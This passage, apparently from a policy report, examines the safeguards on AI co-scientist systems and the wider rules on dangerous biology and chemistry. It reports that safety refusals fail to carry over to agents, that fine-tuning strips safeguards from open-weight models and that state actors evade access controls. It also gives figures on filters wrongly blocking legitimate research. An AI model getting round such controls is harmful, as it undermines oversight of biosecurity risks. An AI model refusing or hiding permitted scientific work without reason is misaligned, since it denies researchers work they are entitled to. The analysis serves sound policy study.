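Gottweis and colleagues distinguish safety risks, such as dual use, from ethical risks, meaning research that breaks a discipline's accepted norms, and Co-Scientist's filters are meant to catch both. For example, an experiment on patients who have not consented is unethical even if nobody could use it to make a weapon.

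### Co-Scientist's safeguards in order

The underlying Gemini model's existing protections are the first safeguard. However, *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) found in October that a model's refusals do not reliably carry over to the science agent built on it, so developers need to test the whole system.

Co-Scientist also runs its own automated review of each research goal a scientist submits, and rejects the goal if it seems unsafe. Stopping a dangerous project at this stage takes the fewest resources, but it is also when the system has the least information about where the project will lead.

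Co-Scientist reviews each hypothesis for safety even if the research goal has passed review, because a harmless goal, such as protecting a crop from disease, may be pursued in dangerous ways. If it finds a hypothesis potentially unsafe, it keeps it out of the tournament, stops developing it and does not show it to the user. Users can still see proposals that the system considers scientifically weak. Hiding a hypothesis is sensible when it really is dangerous, but if the review is wrong, the scientist loses an idea without knowing that it existed.

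Language models can do much of this reviewing because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Gottweis and colleagues caution that such reviewers may not agree with human experts in specialised fields, which are the fields where people use AI co-scientists.

The Meta-review agent, which summarises the whole run, also monitors the overall direction of the research and alerts the user if it seems unsafe. This could reveal a problem that isn't apparent in any single hypothesis. The alert helps a scientist who has started dangerous research unintentionally, but it does little to stop someone who is doing it deliberately.

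Co-Scientist also logs all its activity and the reasoning behind its decisions, including those of the safety review. Logs cannot prevent the first misuse, but an auditor can use them to find an account that has submitted a series of borderline goals. Google Cloud's log entries for business customers contain much less. If Google keeps the fuller records for the commercial version too, it is better placed to notice misuse than the safety officer at the user's institution.

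The last safeguard on the published list is restricted access. Google has not released Co-Scientist's source code, partly because of the risks of letting a capable agent run unmonitored, and partly because the system needs a lot of computing power and depends on Google's internal infrastructure. The *Nature* paper does include pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) and the agents' instructions, so that other scientists can understand the method. The restriction therefore lets Google control its own system, but other teams can build similar ones on other models.

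Google DeepMind had added another layer of safeguards to Co-Scientist by May 2026. It used independent evaluations of how people could misuse the system in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains to develop classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. The classifiers flag unethical research goals and reduce the amount of unsafe information that reaches users. The announcement gives no error rates. The evaluations presumably found gaps in the earlier safeguards, since there would otherwise have been little reason to add more.

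### What a perfect score shows

Gottweis and colleagues tested how well Co-Scientist rejects dangerous research goals. They used leading language models to write 1,200 harmful goals of varying complexity across 40 biomedical and scientific topics, along with just over 2,000 safe goals. Co-Scientist handled all of them correctly. The researchers call the analysis preliminary.

A filter with no failures in 1,200 attempts may still fail occasionally. If it lets through a share $p$ of harmful goals, the chance that it stops all 1,200 is $(1-p)^{1200}$, assuming that the goals are independent of one another. The usual upper limit, with 95% confidence, is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

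$$(1-p)^{1200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1200} \approx 0.0025$$

The test therefore suggests that the failure rate for similar goals is below about 0.25%. The same calculation for the 2,000 safe goals puts the wrongful rejection rate below about 0.15%.

But the goals were probably not independent. Each topic had about 30 harmful goals, and a filter that catches one will often catch the others. In the extreme case, where all the goals on a topic pass or fail together, the test amounts to 40 trials and the upper limit rises to about 7%. The correct upper limit is somewhere between 0.25% and 7%, and nobody can narrow that range without seeing the goals.

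The result is weak evidence about other kinds of goals. Language models may write harmful requests that are more explicit, or more alike, than those of someone trying to hide their intent. The test also covered only the review of goals, not how often the later review catches an unsafe hypothesis that arises from a safe goal, although Gottweis and colleagues say developers should test every component separately. The 2025 preprint already reported the perfect score on harmful goals, so the test probably does not measure the classifiers announced in 2026.

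Google is keeping the test set private but offers it on request. Keeping it private is reasonable because a list of 1,200 harmful research goals could give someone ideas, and a public test would lose its value once developers started training their filters on it. But readers have to trust Google's account of what it tested unless an independent group requests the set and repeats the test.

### Access rules at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

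*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, argues that no single safeguard is enough and that access control matters most, because it determines whether a developer can enforce the others. A company can monitor or close an account only if people have to use the model through the company.

Three large developers have taken different approaches to access in biology. Google has an intended-use policy for its public science tools, and Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes separate access for trusted partners. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out one access tier for its ordinary models, and its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a stricter tier for its life-sciences model. Bettelheim and Owens report on Anthropic's approach.

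| System | Who can use it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google: Hypothesis Generation | Scientific researchers whom Google admits | Check all claims against sources; take responsibility for later testing; do not rely on the output in ways that could put people at risk |
| Google DeepMind: latest AI systems | Trusted researchers and partners | Work on vaccines and other defences against disease |
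| OpenAI: ordinary models, for biology research | Organisations that pass its vetting | Prove identity and affiliation; keep to approved uses; control insider risks; report suspected misuse within 24 hours |
| OpenAI: GPT‑Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | Do research with a clear public benefit; have safety oversight; limit access to approved users in secure environments |
| Anthropic: recent Claude models | Users in general, with limits on biology queries that people could misuse | Anthropic expects access to such content to require evidence about the account and the institution |

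OpenAI's conditions are the most specific. An organisation applying for the ordinary models must show that the research fits its mission. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. If someone breaks the terms and a third party suffers a loss, the customer generally has to cover OpenAI's costs, which gives the customer a financial reason to supervise its staff.

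Google's policy for Hypothesis Generation puts more of the responsibility on the individual scientist. It describes the intended users and what they must check, but not how Google verifies that someone is a scientist. Google may do more than the policy describes. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* reports that the company uses classifiers to flag risky activity in real time, analyses logs, and runs randomised trials to test whether Gemini could help someone overcome the obstacles that currently stop them from causing harm. Such trials measure the danger more directly than a count of refusals, since a model may answer a worrying question without giving any real help.

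Google treats its trusted partners' access as a "low-risk" restricted release, not a public deployment, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told the outlet that the company would not launch a model that reached a critical level of capability without suitable safeguards. King said in July 2026 that none had reached it, a judgement that rests on Google's own evaluations.

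#### Why verifying users is not enough

Checking a user's affiliation works well against an impostor or a lone amateur, but less well if the institution itself is the problem. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with risky experiments on dangerous viruses. Anthropic linked significant dual-use research to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls".

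A scientist at a state laboratory can have a real degree, a real employer and a plausible project. Anthropic acknowledges that intent is difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide it, and argues that developers need to retain some data to spot misuse. The five cases show that a developer has to keep monitoring users after admitting them, though Anthropic did not take them as evidence that Claude was making a biological attack imminent. This monitoring conflicts with the wishes of scientists who want to keep unpublished ideas private, including some Ai2 interviewed.

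#### Microsoft's arrangement for sensitive data

Developers also need a way to share dangerous research data with scientists who can use it to improve safeguards. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how a non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), handles requests for sensitive data and code from Microsoft's work on protein design. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. The material is tiered by potential hazard, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality before they receive anything.

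IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work. The journal *Science* accepted the restrictions on access when it published the research. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

This has an advantage over the access programmes of Google and OpenAI, because the company that produced the material does not decide who sees it. An independent committee could likewise give Google's 1,200 harmful goals to qualified evaluators, who could check the perfect score and try the goals on other AI co-scientists. A committee is too slow for everyday use of an AI co-scientist, though, because a researcher may submit several goals in a day.

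### The cost of blocking legitimate research

*BioFirewall* (2026) presents a screen for AI agents that design genetic material. It reports results on legitimate work as well as harmful requests, because a filter that rejects everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests. The screen wrongly flagged 6.8% of 605 clearly harmless genes. It refused none of 288 legitimate research items, which puts the rate of wrongful refusal below about 1% by the same calculation as for Co-Scientist.

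*BioFirewall* also tested 120 genes that deserve caution but have legitimate uses, and the screen correctly flagged all of them without refusing any. The difference between flagging and refusing is important because a refusal can end a project, while a flag can lead to a question or a human review, which takes some of the scientist's time.

Even a low error rate can affect many more honest users than dangerous ones, because dangerous users are rare. Suppose one research goal in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches every harmful goal but also blocks 1% of legitimate ones. It will block about 100 legitimate goals for each harmful one. If it instead flags 6.8% of legitimate goals for review, someone has to review about 680 of them for each harmful goal found. This adds to the verification burden, and reviewers risk becoming inattentive, just as they do with routine approvals in an automated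 laboratory.

Blocking 100 legitimate goals is a nuisance, but strict filters may still be justified because one successful attack with a pathogen could kill a great many people. The argument for them is weaker in most of materials science, where an accident is usually confined to the laboratory. A single threshold for all three fields would be too loose for some virology or too strict for most work on semiconductors.

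The burden also falls unevenly. A large drug company can easily appoint someone to watch for insider threats, but a small university laboratory may struggle to. OpenAI opened GPT‑Rosalind first to qualified business customers in the United States, in April 2026, and to eligible organisations elsewhere only in September. A scientist without an institution has no obvious way to get access, however good the project. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offsets this for some defensive work by announcing sponsored access for trusted developers who build tools against biological threats.

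*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biology questions a model refuses, proposes different rules for different kinds of content. Models would refuse questions in the most hazardous category for everyone except researchers who test the safeguards. Scientists with verified identities and institutional oversight could get answers in a second category, with tighter limits for especially dangerous biological agents. Anyone could get answers to questions in the benchmark's harmless set. This seems better than one refusal policy for everyone, but it depends on verifying users. *BioTIER* notes that nobody has systematically deployed such verification for AI biosecurity, though neighbouring fields already verify people through their institutions.

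Developers could reduce the harm from mistakes by telling users when the system has blocked something and letting them appeal to a person. Gottweis and colleagues suggest sending uncertain outputs for manual review, and Co-Scientist already records reasons that a reviewer could examine. If the system hides hypotheses, it could report how many without describing them. A scientist who gets no explanation may switch to a system with weaker safeguards, and the first developer can then no longer see what the scientist does.

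### Systems that anyone can download

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Scientists have good reasons to want open weights. A hospital can run the model on patient data without sending the data to a company, and another laboratory can repeat a study years later with exactly the same version. Having the weights also makes it much easier to study how the model works.

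The developer loses most of the controls described so far when the system runs on somebody else's computer. It cannot see the research goals, close an account or update a filter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that further training has already stripped safeguards from open-weight models. Robin is a mixed case, because the companies that supply its commercial models can still refuse requests and suspend accounts.

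Specialised biological models raise the same problem. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers at six universities have warned that developers often release such models without basic safety assessments. Some experts prefer purpose-built systems like AlphaFold because these systems do not plan and act by themselves. That removes the risks of autonomy, but a narrow model can still produce something dangerous in its own field, so it also needs a safety assessment before release.

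The most promising safeguard for open models is to keep the most hazardous material out of their training data, because users can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can restore missing knowledge. *BioTIER* recommends this for its most hazardous category. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting biological data into levels and restricting only the highest levels. Qualified researchers would use the restricted data in trusted research environments, which are secure computing facilities that check users' credentials and monitor their activity. Their institutions would sign agreements to use the data only for projects in the public interest.

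The proposal leaves most biological data open, so most scientists would notice no change. It would hurt those who want to train an open model on the restricted data, including some vaccine researchers. They could still train a model inside a secure facility, but might not be allowed to publish its weights. Governments would also have to pay for the facilities, and experts would have to agree on which data belong in the top levels.

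Restricting data now does not affect models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies. The remaining checks on users of those models are outside the software, such as an institution's review of the experiment and a DNA supplier's screening of the order.

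## Government rules on dangerous research and on ordering DNA and chemicals

Governments decide how strict these outside checks are and whom they cover. A rule on dangerous research can name the organisms and substances it applies to, or apply to any work likely to cause serious harm. The United States used both methods in 2026. A policy released on 28 July stops federal funding for certain risky biological research, and a policy of 5 November sets conditions for selling synthetic DNA to federally funded scientists.

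### Lists of agents and judgements about consequences

A list-based rule names pathogens, toxins or chemicals and sets requirements for them. The US Federal Select Agent Program, for instance, makes laboratories register before they hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Scientists can quickly check whether such a rule applies, inspectors can compare the list with the contents of a freezer, and software can check large numbers of orders against it. But the rule also covers routine experiments on listed organisms, and it misses alarming experiments on unlisted ones.

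A rule about consequences applies to experiments based on what they might produce, so it can cover an organism that does not exist yet. This matters for AI co-scientists because they rank their own proposals partly by novelty. But someone has to predict the result, which is hardest for a proposal without precedent, and two competent committees may reach different conclusions.

Synthetic cells are engineered systems that range from mixtures of biochemicals that cannot reproduce to entities with a genome. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that they fit badly into rules that start from a known organism or sequence, as lists do. Building on a report by the US National Academies, Tucholski favours assessing a system by its properties, its intended use and where people will use it. A reviewer would then ask whether the system can copy itself or survive outdoors,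 without first deciding what kind of organism it is. Tucholski also supplies structured questions about benefits and risks so that different committees judge similar cases consistently.

A rule about consequences works better for new kinds of proposals, if someone competent has time to apply it. Time explains much of the difference between the two American policies. The July policy relies on judgement because a review board can spend three months on a research project. A DNA supplier needs a quick answer for every order, so the November policy relies on software and an official list of worrying sequences, with an algorithm for deciding what belongs on the list.

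### The US policy on high-risk life sciences research

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries out an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. It replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and the oversight set out in policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The Select Agent Program and export controls remain in force.

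The policy has two broad categories. Dangerous gain-of-function research gives a biological agent properties that make it more dangerous. International research of concern is work abroad that involves hostile or poorly supervised partners. In each category, the government will not fund some research and may fund other research after a review.

| Research | What it covers | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
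| Dangerous gain-of-function | Work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | None |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Work that could potentially lead to one of those outcomes, with the same possible harm | Possible after review by an independent board |
| Research with countries or entities of concern | Work in a country of concern, or abroad with an institution or person of concern | None |
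| Other risky international research | Work that could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

The seven outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which hosts it infects, weakening the effect of immunity or treatment, and bringing back an extinct agent. The policy also counts creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. For any of these outcomes to count, the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or large losses in farming.

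The policy separates banned projects from reviewable ones mostly by probability. A project is banned if it carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, and reviewable if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". It falls into neither group if they think the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no numbers for these terms, so a committee that puts the chance at 10% has to decide for itself whether that is substantial.

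#### Who reviews a project

Suppose an investigator wants to learn why a plant virus infects only some varieties of a crop, and the experiments might change which plants it can infect. The investigator has to decide whether the project meets either definition of gain-of-function research and confirm the decision in writing. If the project might meet one, the investigator and an institutional review entity (a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise) analyse the risks and benefits before the application goes to the funder.

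If the funder is interested, the two write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must include any changes needed to keep the experiments out of the banned group. A single federal board, the independent third-party review body, then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It can take 30 days or less in a declared health or agricultural emergency, or when the research is critical to national security. The funder then decides whether to award the grant. If it does, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan.

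Each institution that receives federal life sciences money must appoint an official contact, train its researchers every year and certify that its applications are truthful. It must also evaluate privately funded projects against the same definitions and report the worrying ones annually. The funding ban does not cover those projects, and a company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. A drug company that pays for all its own research could therefore act on an AI co-scientist's suggestion without any review under this policy. An interagency group will look at further measures for private research.

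#### Penalties and timetable

A researcher or institution that breaks the policy can lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The government may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the employer. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff, and perhaps to reject borderline projects that the policy would allow.

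The penalties are severe, but violations may go undetected. Funders must look for risky projects that investigators did not flag, and the federal board may randomly audit up to 25% of negative declarations each year. That chance of an audit may still be enough to deter a university with hundreds of millions of dollars in grants.

The policy gives agencies 90 days to set up the board and institutions 180 days to set up their committees. It gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another. This inconsistency is unfortunate because the policy threatens people with five years without funding. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day figure. Projects that NIH had already flagged under the 2025 order stay paused until the guidance and the board exist.

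### When an AI proposal triggers review

The policy does not require anyone to submit an AI co-scientist's ranked list of hypotheses to a review committee, even if one of the hypotheses is alarming. It applies once a research proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent in one of the ways the policy describes, even if the idea came from a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research, such as using software to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved.

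An investigator who applies for federal money to build such software still has to make the written declaration, because the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. The investigator will normally declare that the project is not gain-of-function research, since the definition of that term requires research "with a biological agent".

Waiting for a plan makes some sense, because scientists will never pursue most of an AI co-scientist's hypotheses. But the information in a detailed design can be dangerous before anyone starts lab work, and the policy lists an "information hazard" among the possible harms to society. At that stage, the main protection is still the developer's own filters, if the system has any.

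Under the policy, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to monitor advances where biology meets AI, including computer-only research. The policy gives the group no deadline and no power to stop anything, so Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) overstates its role in calling it a new oversight body that will review how scientists use and develop the technology. The federal review board's required expertise includes cybersecurity and ethics but not AI, though the board can add other fields.

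For laboratories that already use an AI co-scientist, the hardest part of the policy may be having to keep evaluating research after the grant arrives. If a funded project starts to look like potential gain-of-function research, the investigator should halt it, do an initial risk analysis with the institution's committee and inform the funder. If the work may meet the definition of dangerous research, the investigator has to stop immediately and notify the funder and the institution within 24 hours.

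A system like Robin suggests new experiments after each round of results, so a project can move away from its approved plan in small steps that each look reasonable. To catch this, a laboratory could compare each new round of suggestions with the original declaration before anyone starts work. A self-driving laboratory would have to do so before the software sends instructions to the robots, because the next experiment might otherwise finish overnight, before the investigator could stop it.

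### The government's case and the researchers' objections

The government argues that some experiments could do so much damage that their benefits cannot justify them. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presents the policy as the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. He has also argued that the risks of all biomedical research must be assessed and that researchers, institutions and funders must answer for the result. An independent board is an improvement in this respect, because the agency that wanted to fund a project previously had a larger part in judging its danger.

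*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health-preparedness agency ASPR, describes the new policy as "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective ones. Many infectious-disease researchers think the policy is unclear. ASM (2026), the society formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, supports strong oversight but finds the definitions broad and the line between "dangerous" and "potential" cases ambiguous. It expects the policy to stop work that would help the country respond to outbreaks.

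Some of the criticism comes from people who wanted tougher rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of risky pathogen research, says the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). His objection carries particular weight because he has no obvious interest in protecting the research. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The text does not support that reading, since it explicitly permits the development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures, but the policy could still have that effect.

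The pauses of 2025 give some idea of how cautious officials apply a broad definition. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (科技导报, 2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects remain suspended and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the halted work involved antibodies. Officials chose these projects under the 2025 order rather than the finished policy, so the new board may release many of them.

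CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training than risk prohibiting useful studies. That spending would reduce accidents, but it would not help with experiments whose results are dangerous to publish.

The policy's definition is broad enough to cover unprecedented proposals, but that breadth worries researchers. A narrower definition would give up some of that coverage, whereas publishing decisions could reduce the uncertainty without changing the definition. The board must publicly report its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive details. If the reports explain why one project passed and a similar one failed, investigators will be able to compare their own plans with those cases, which is more useful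 than comparing them with the definition's general wording.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists who want to test a new gene or protein often order the DNA from a company, which builds it from a sequence sent over the internet. In nucleic acid synthesis screening, the company checks what was ordered and who ordered it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice, which began in the industry, to 2002, when scientists showed that they could build a virus chemically. By the middle of that decade, private organisations had developed screening software for voluntary use.

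In 2024, the US government made screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders a condition of federal life sciences funding (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Under that framework, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. A May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace it, and the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

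#### What grantees and suppliers must do

Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The most detailed account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

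To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. If the software flags an order, the screening system reports it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve. A university biologist who orders the gene for a harmless fluorescent protein should notice little beyond an identity check.

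New benchtop DNA synthesisers will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This matters for automated research because a self-driving laboratory with its own synthesiser could otherwise go from an AI system's design to finished DNA without an outside company seeing the order.

The penalties resemble those in the July policy, with immediate loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility and possible consequences for the whole institution. Compliance also affects federal payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The duties take effect in phases over 340 days, and the policy will be fully in force in October 2027.

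#### The standards institute's role

NIST will do most of the technical work. It will write standards for screening and customer verification, maintain the official list of sequences of concern and the algorithm behind it, and set reporting procedures. It will also red-team the screening software and the suppliers, so certification will depend on test results as well as companies' own claims.

NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", which nobody has guaranteed, and Endy worries that the institute has a lot to do in a short time. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes NIST's benchmarks for screening tools as maturing. But NIST must verify screeners before suppliers can be certified, so a lack of funding could delay suppliers' certification. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects biosafety officers at research institutions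 to have a heavy extra workload too.

#### Who is left out

The policy's most important limit is that it applies only where federal funding is involved, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers without certification. The policy encourages screening of all orders but has no means of enforcing it. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may find it easier to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes they will, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost.

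Gronvall points out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to newly sold benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require them to. Gronvall considers screening necessary but sees it as one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

Congress could extend the screening duty to every supplier. NTI wants it to combine two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law covering all US providers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year, and NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences. A law would also be harder to undo than the present policy, which a later administration could revise without Congress.

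Requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders and keep records has unusually wide support in industry. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in June whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. Both groups have self-interested reasons to support the proposal, though that doesn't make it a bad one. DNA companies that screen orders now compete with others that avoid the expense, and AI developers benefit from a safeguard that someone else operates and pays for.

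### Chemicals and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The main international rule in chemistry is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and binds nearly every country. It treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A hospital may therefore keep a highly toxic cancer drug in amounts that match its patients' needs, but a person who collects the same drug to poison people possesses a chemical weapon.

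Because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals by purpose, it would already cover a molecule that no chemist had ever described if an AI system proposed it and somebody made it to hurt people. The Biological Weapons Convention works in much the same way, though it has no inspectorate. Inspectors cannot tell what a chemical is for by looking at a flask, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also has three lists, called schedules, which make the ban practical to check. They determine much of what countries have to declare and what international inspectors visit. The general ban still applies to chemicals that are not on the lists.

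The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, which must pass criminal laws that apply to people and companies. It bans developing chemical weapons, so design work done for a hostile purpose could arguably break it before anyone makes the chemical. A chemist looking for a medicine has no such purpose, and if an AI co-scientist suggests a toxic molecule, the Convention does not require anyone to review the suggestion.

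The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, launched a research challenge in 2024 on uses of AI that could support its work. It also held a global conference on AI in Morocco that year, and its Scientific Advisory Board has since set up a temporary working group on the subject. The OPCW is studying benefits as well as dangers, since the software that helps a chemist plan a synthesis may also help an inspector interpret a sample. The working group only gives advice, and the OPCW cannot license an AI co-scientist or inspect the company that runs it.

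Chemistry has no general equivalent of the duty to screen DNA orders. Neither the Convention nor US federal law requires every company that synthesises custom molecules to check each requested structure against an official standard and verify each customer. Legal duties apply mostly to listed substances. For example, exporters need licences for some chemicals, and European Union law requires sellers of certain explosives ingredients to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Many custom manufacturers vet their customers anyway, for legal and commercial reasons.

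Applying DNA screening in full to chemicals would be difficult, because scientists cannot reliably predict a new molecule's toxicity from its structure, and many starting materials have thousands of ordinary uses. The DNA rules on checking customers would be much easier to apply. A custom manufacturer can verify who is ordering and keep records for eight years without predicting anything about the molecule. This would be a reasonable first step if AI co-scientists lead to many more orders for compounds that nobody has made before.

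Materials science has even less of this kind of regulation. Most new materials fall under ordinary rules on workplace safety, waste and product approval, which seems proportionate as long as the main danger is to the people making them.

### Rules in other places

Hopkins examines initiatives on screening synthetic DNA in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand alongside the American one. Britain also has binding rules on laboratory work with genetically modified organisms, which apply regardless of who funds the research. Laboratories must assess the risk, and for more hazardous work they must notify the regulator or wait for consent.

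The European Union has similar binding rules for genetically modified microbes. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would add EU-wide duties for companies that sell biotechnology products of concern, including synthetic DNA. It would go further than the American policy by covering sales to privately funded customers.

China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in 2021, sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires organisations to obtain approval or file a record with the authorities before doing high-risk or medium-risk work. It also bars individuals from buying or possessing certain controlled equipment and biological materials. The law's coverage depends on the activity and the person, whereas coverage in the United States depends on who funds the research.

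In 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) published a global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It addresses the risks from laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and dual-use research together, and sets out values and practical tools that governments, funders, institutions and publishers can use to manage them. Countries can ignore it without penalty. It is most useful to countries writing their first rules with few specialists.

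A law that regulates an activity covers companies that a funding condition misses, which is a considerable advantage because much of the investment in AI co-scientists is private. But the British and European laws on modified organisms also regulate physical work, so an AI-generated hypothesis alone does not trigger them.

American purchasing power may affect screening abroad more than any treaty. Hopkins argues that access to the US market could push foreign suppliers to screen orders without a diplomatic agreement. A European company that wants to sell DNA to American universities would need certification, and might then screen its other customers the same way. This pressure is weakest on suppliers that never sell to Americans.

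### Why more experiments call for more biosafety

Most rules that mention AI and biology address misuse. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that studies AI policy, argues that a rise in AI-driven experiments calls for more biosafety as well as more biosecurity. An honest scientist with an approved project and a properly screened DNA order can still have an accident in the lab.

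The number of accidents to expect, $A$, is the number of experiments $n$ multiplied by the average chance of an accident in each one, $p$:

$$A = n \times p$$

If AI triples the number of experiments and nothing else changes, accidents triple too. If laboratories also halve the risk of each experiment, perhaps because robots do more of the handling, there are still 50% more accidents than before. To keep the number of accidents constant, laboratories would have to cut the risk per experiment to a third of its original level.

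The argument depends on AI leading to more hazardous experiments, and nobody has measured whether it does. Laboratory capacity limits $n$, as it limits the testing of proposals. Extra experiments on harmless cells would matter little, and better proposals could reduce the number of experiments needed to reach an answer. But a chemist who starts growing bacteria because a system suggested it may have a higher $p$ than a microbiologist would.

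Automation can raise or lower risk. A robot keeps people away from routine hazards, but staff still have to clean and repair it and deal with spills, including outside working hours. Staff who rarely handle a hazardous material may also be less practised when they need to. Laboratories should plan for maintenance and breakdowns as well as normal operation before they let software run experiments unattended.

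NIH's current biosafety guidelines date back nearly 50 years and cover genetically engineered material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposes extending them to all biohazards, including unmodified disease-causing organisms and toxins, while removing unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. The policy would then cover an AI-suggested experiment on a natural pathogen even if it involved no genetic modification. It would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

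The draft would also change what institutions must report. According to a comparison NIH (2026) published with the draft, they would have to tell the agency about any confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, any escape that could endanger the community, and every incident at the two highest containment levels. NIH would approve each institution's written assurance that it follows the policy, and the assurance would last four years. Public comment closed on 19 October.

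People will learn little about AI from incident reports unless laboratories also record how many experiments they run and which ones an AI system proposed or carried out. Ten accidents in a year could mean that automated laboratories are dangerous, or that they ran a hundred times as many experiments as other laboratories. With counts of both accidents and experiments, a biosafety committee could estimate $p$ for its own laboratory and decide whether the next increase in automation is safe. The committee would also need more time, since the people who inspect cabinets and train staff will often have to handle the new rules on screening and risky research too.

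## Credit for discoveries made with AI

Laboratory records of which experiments an AI system proposed also make it easier to decide who deserves credit for them. Scientists use "credit" to mean at least four things, and people who argue about AI discoveries often mean different ones.
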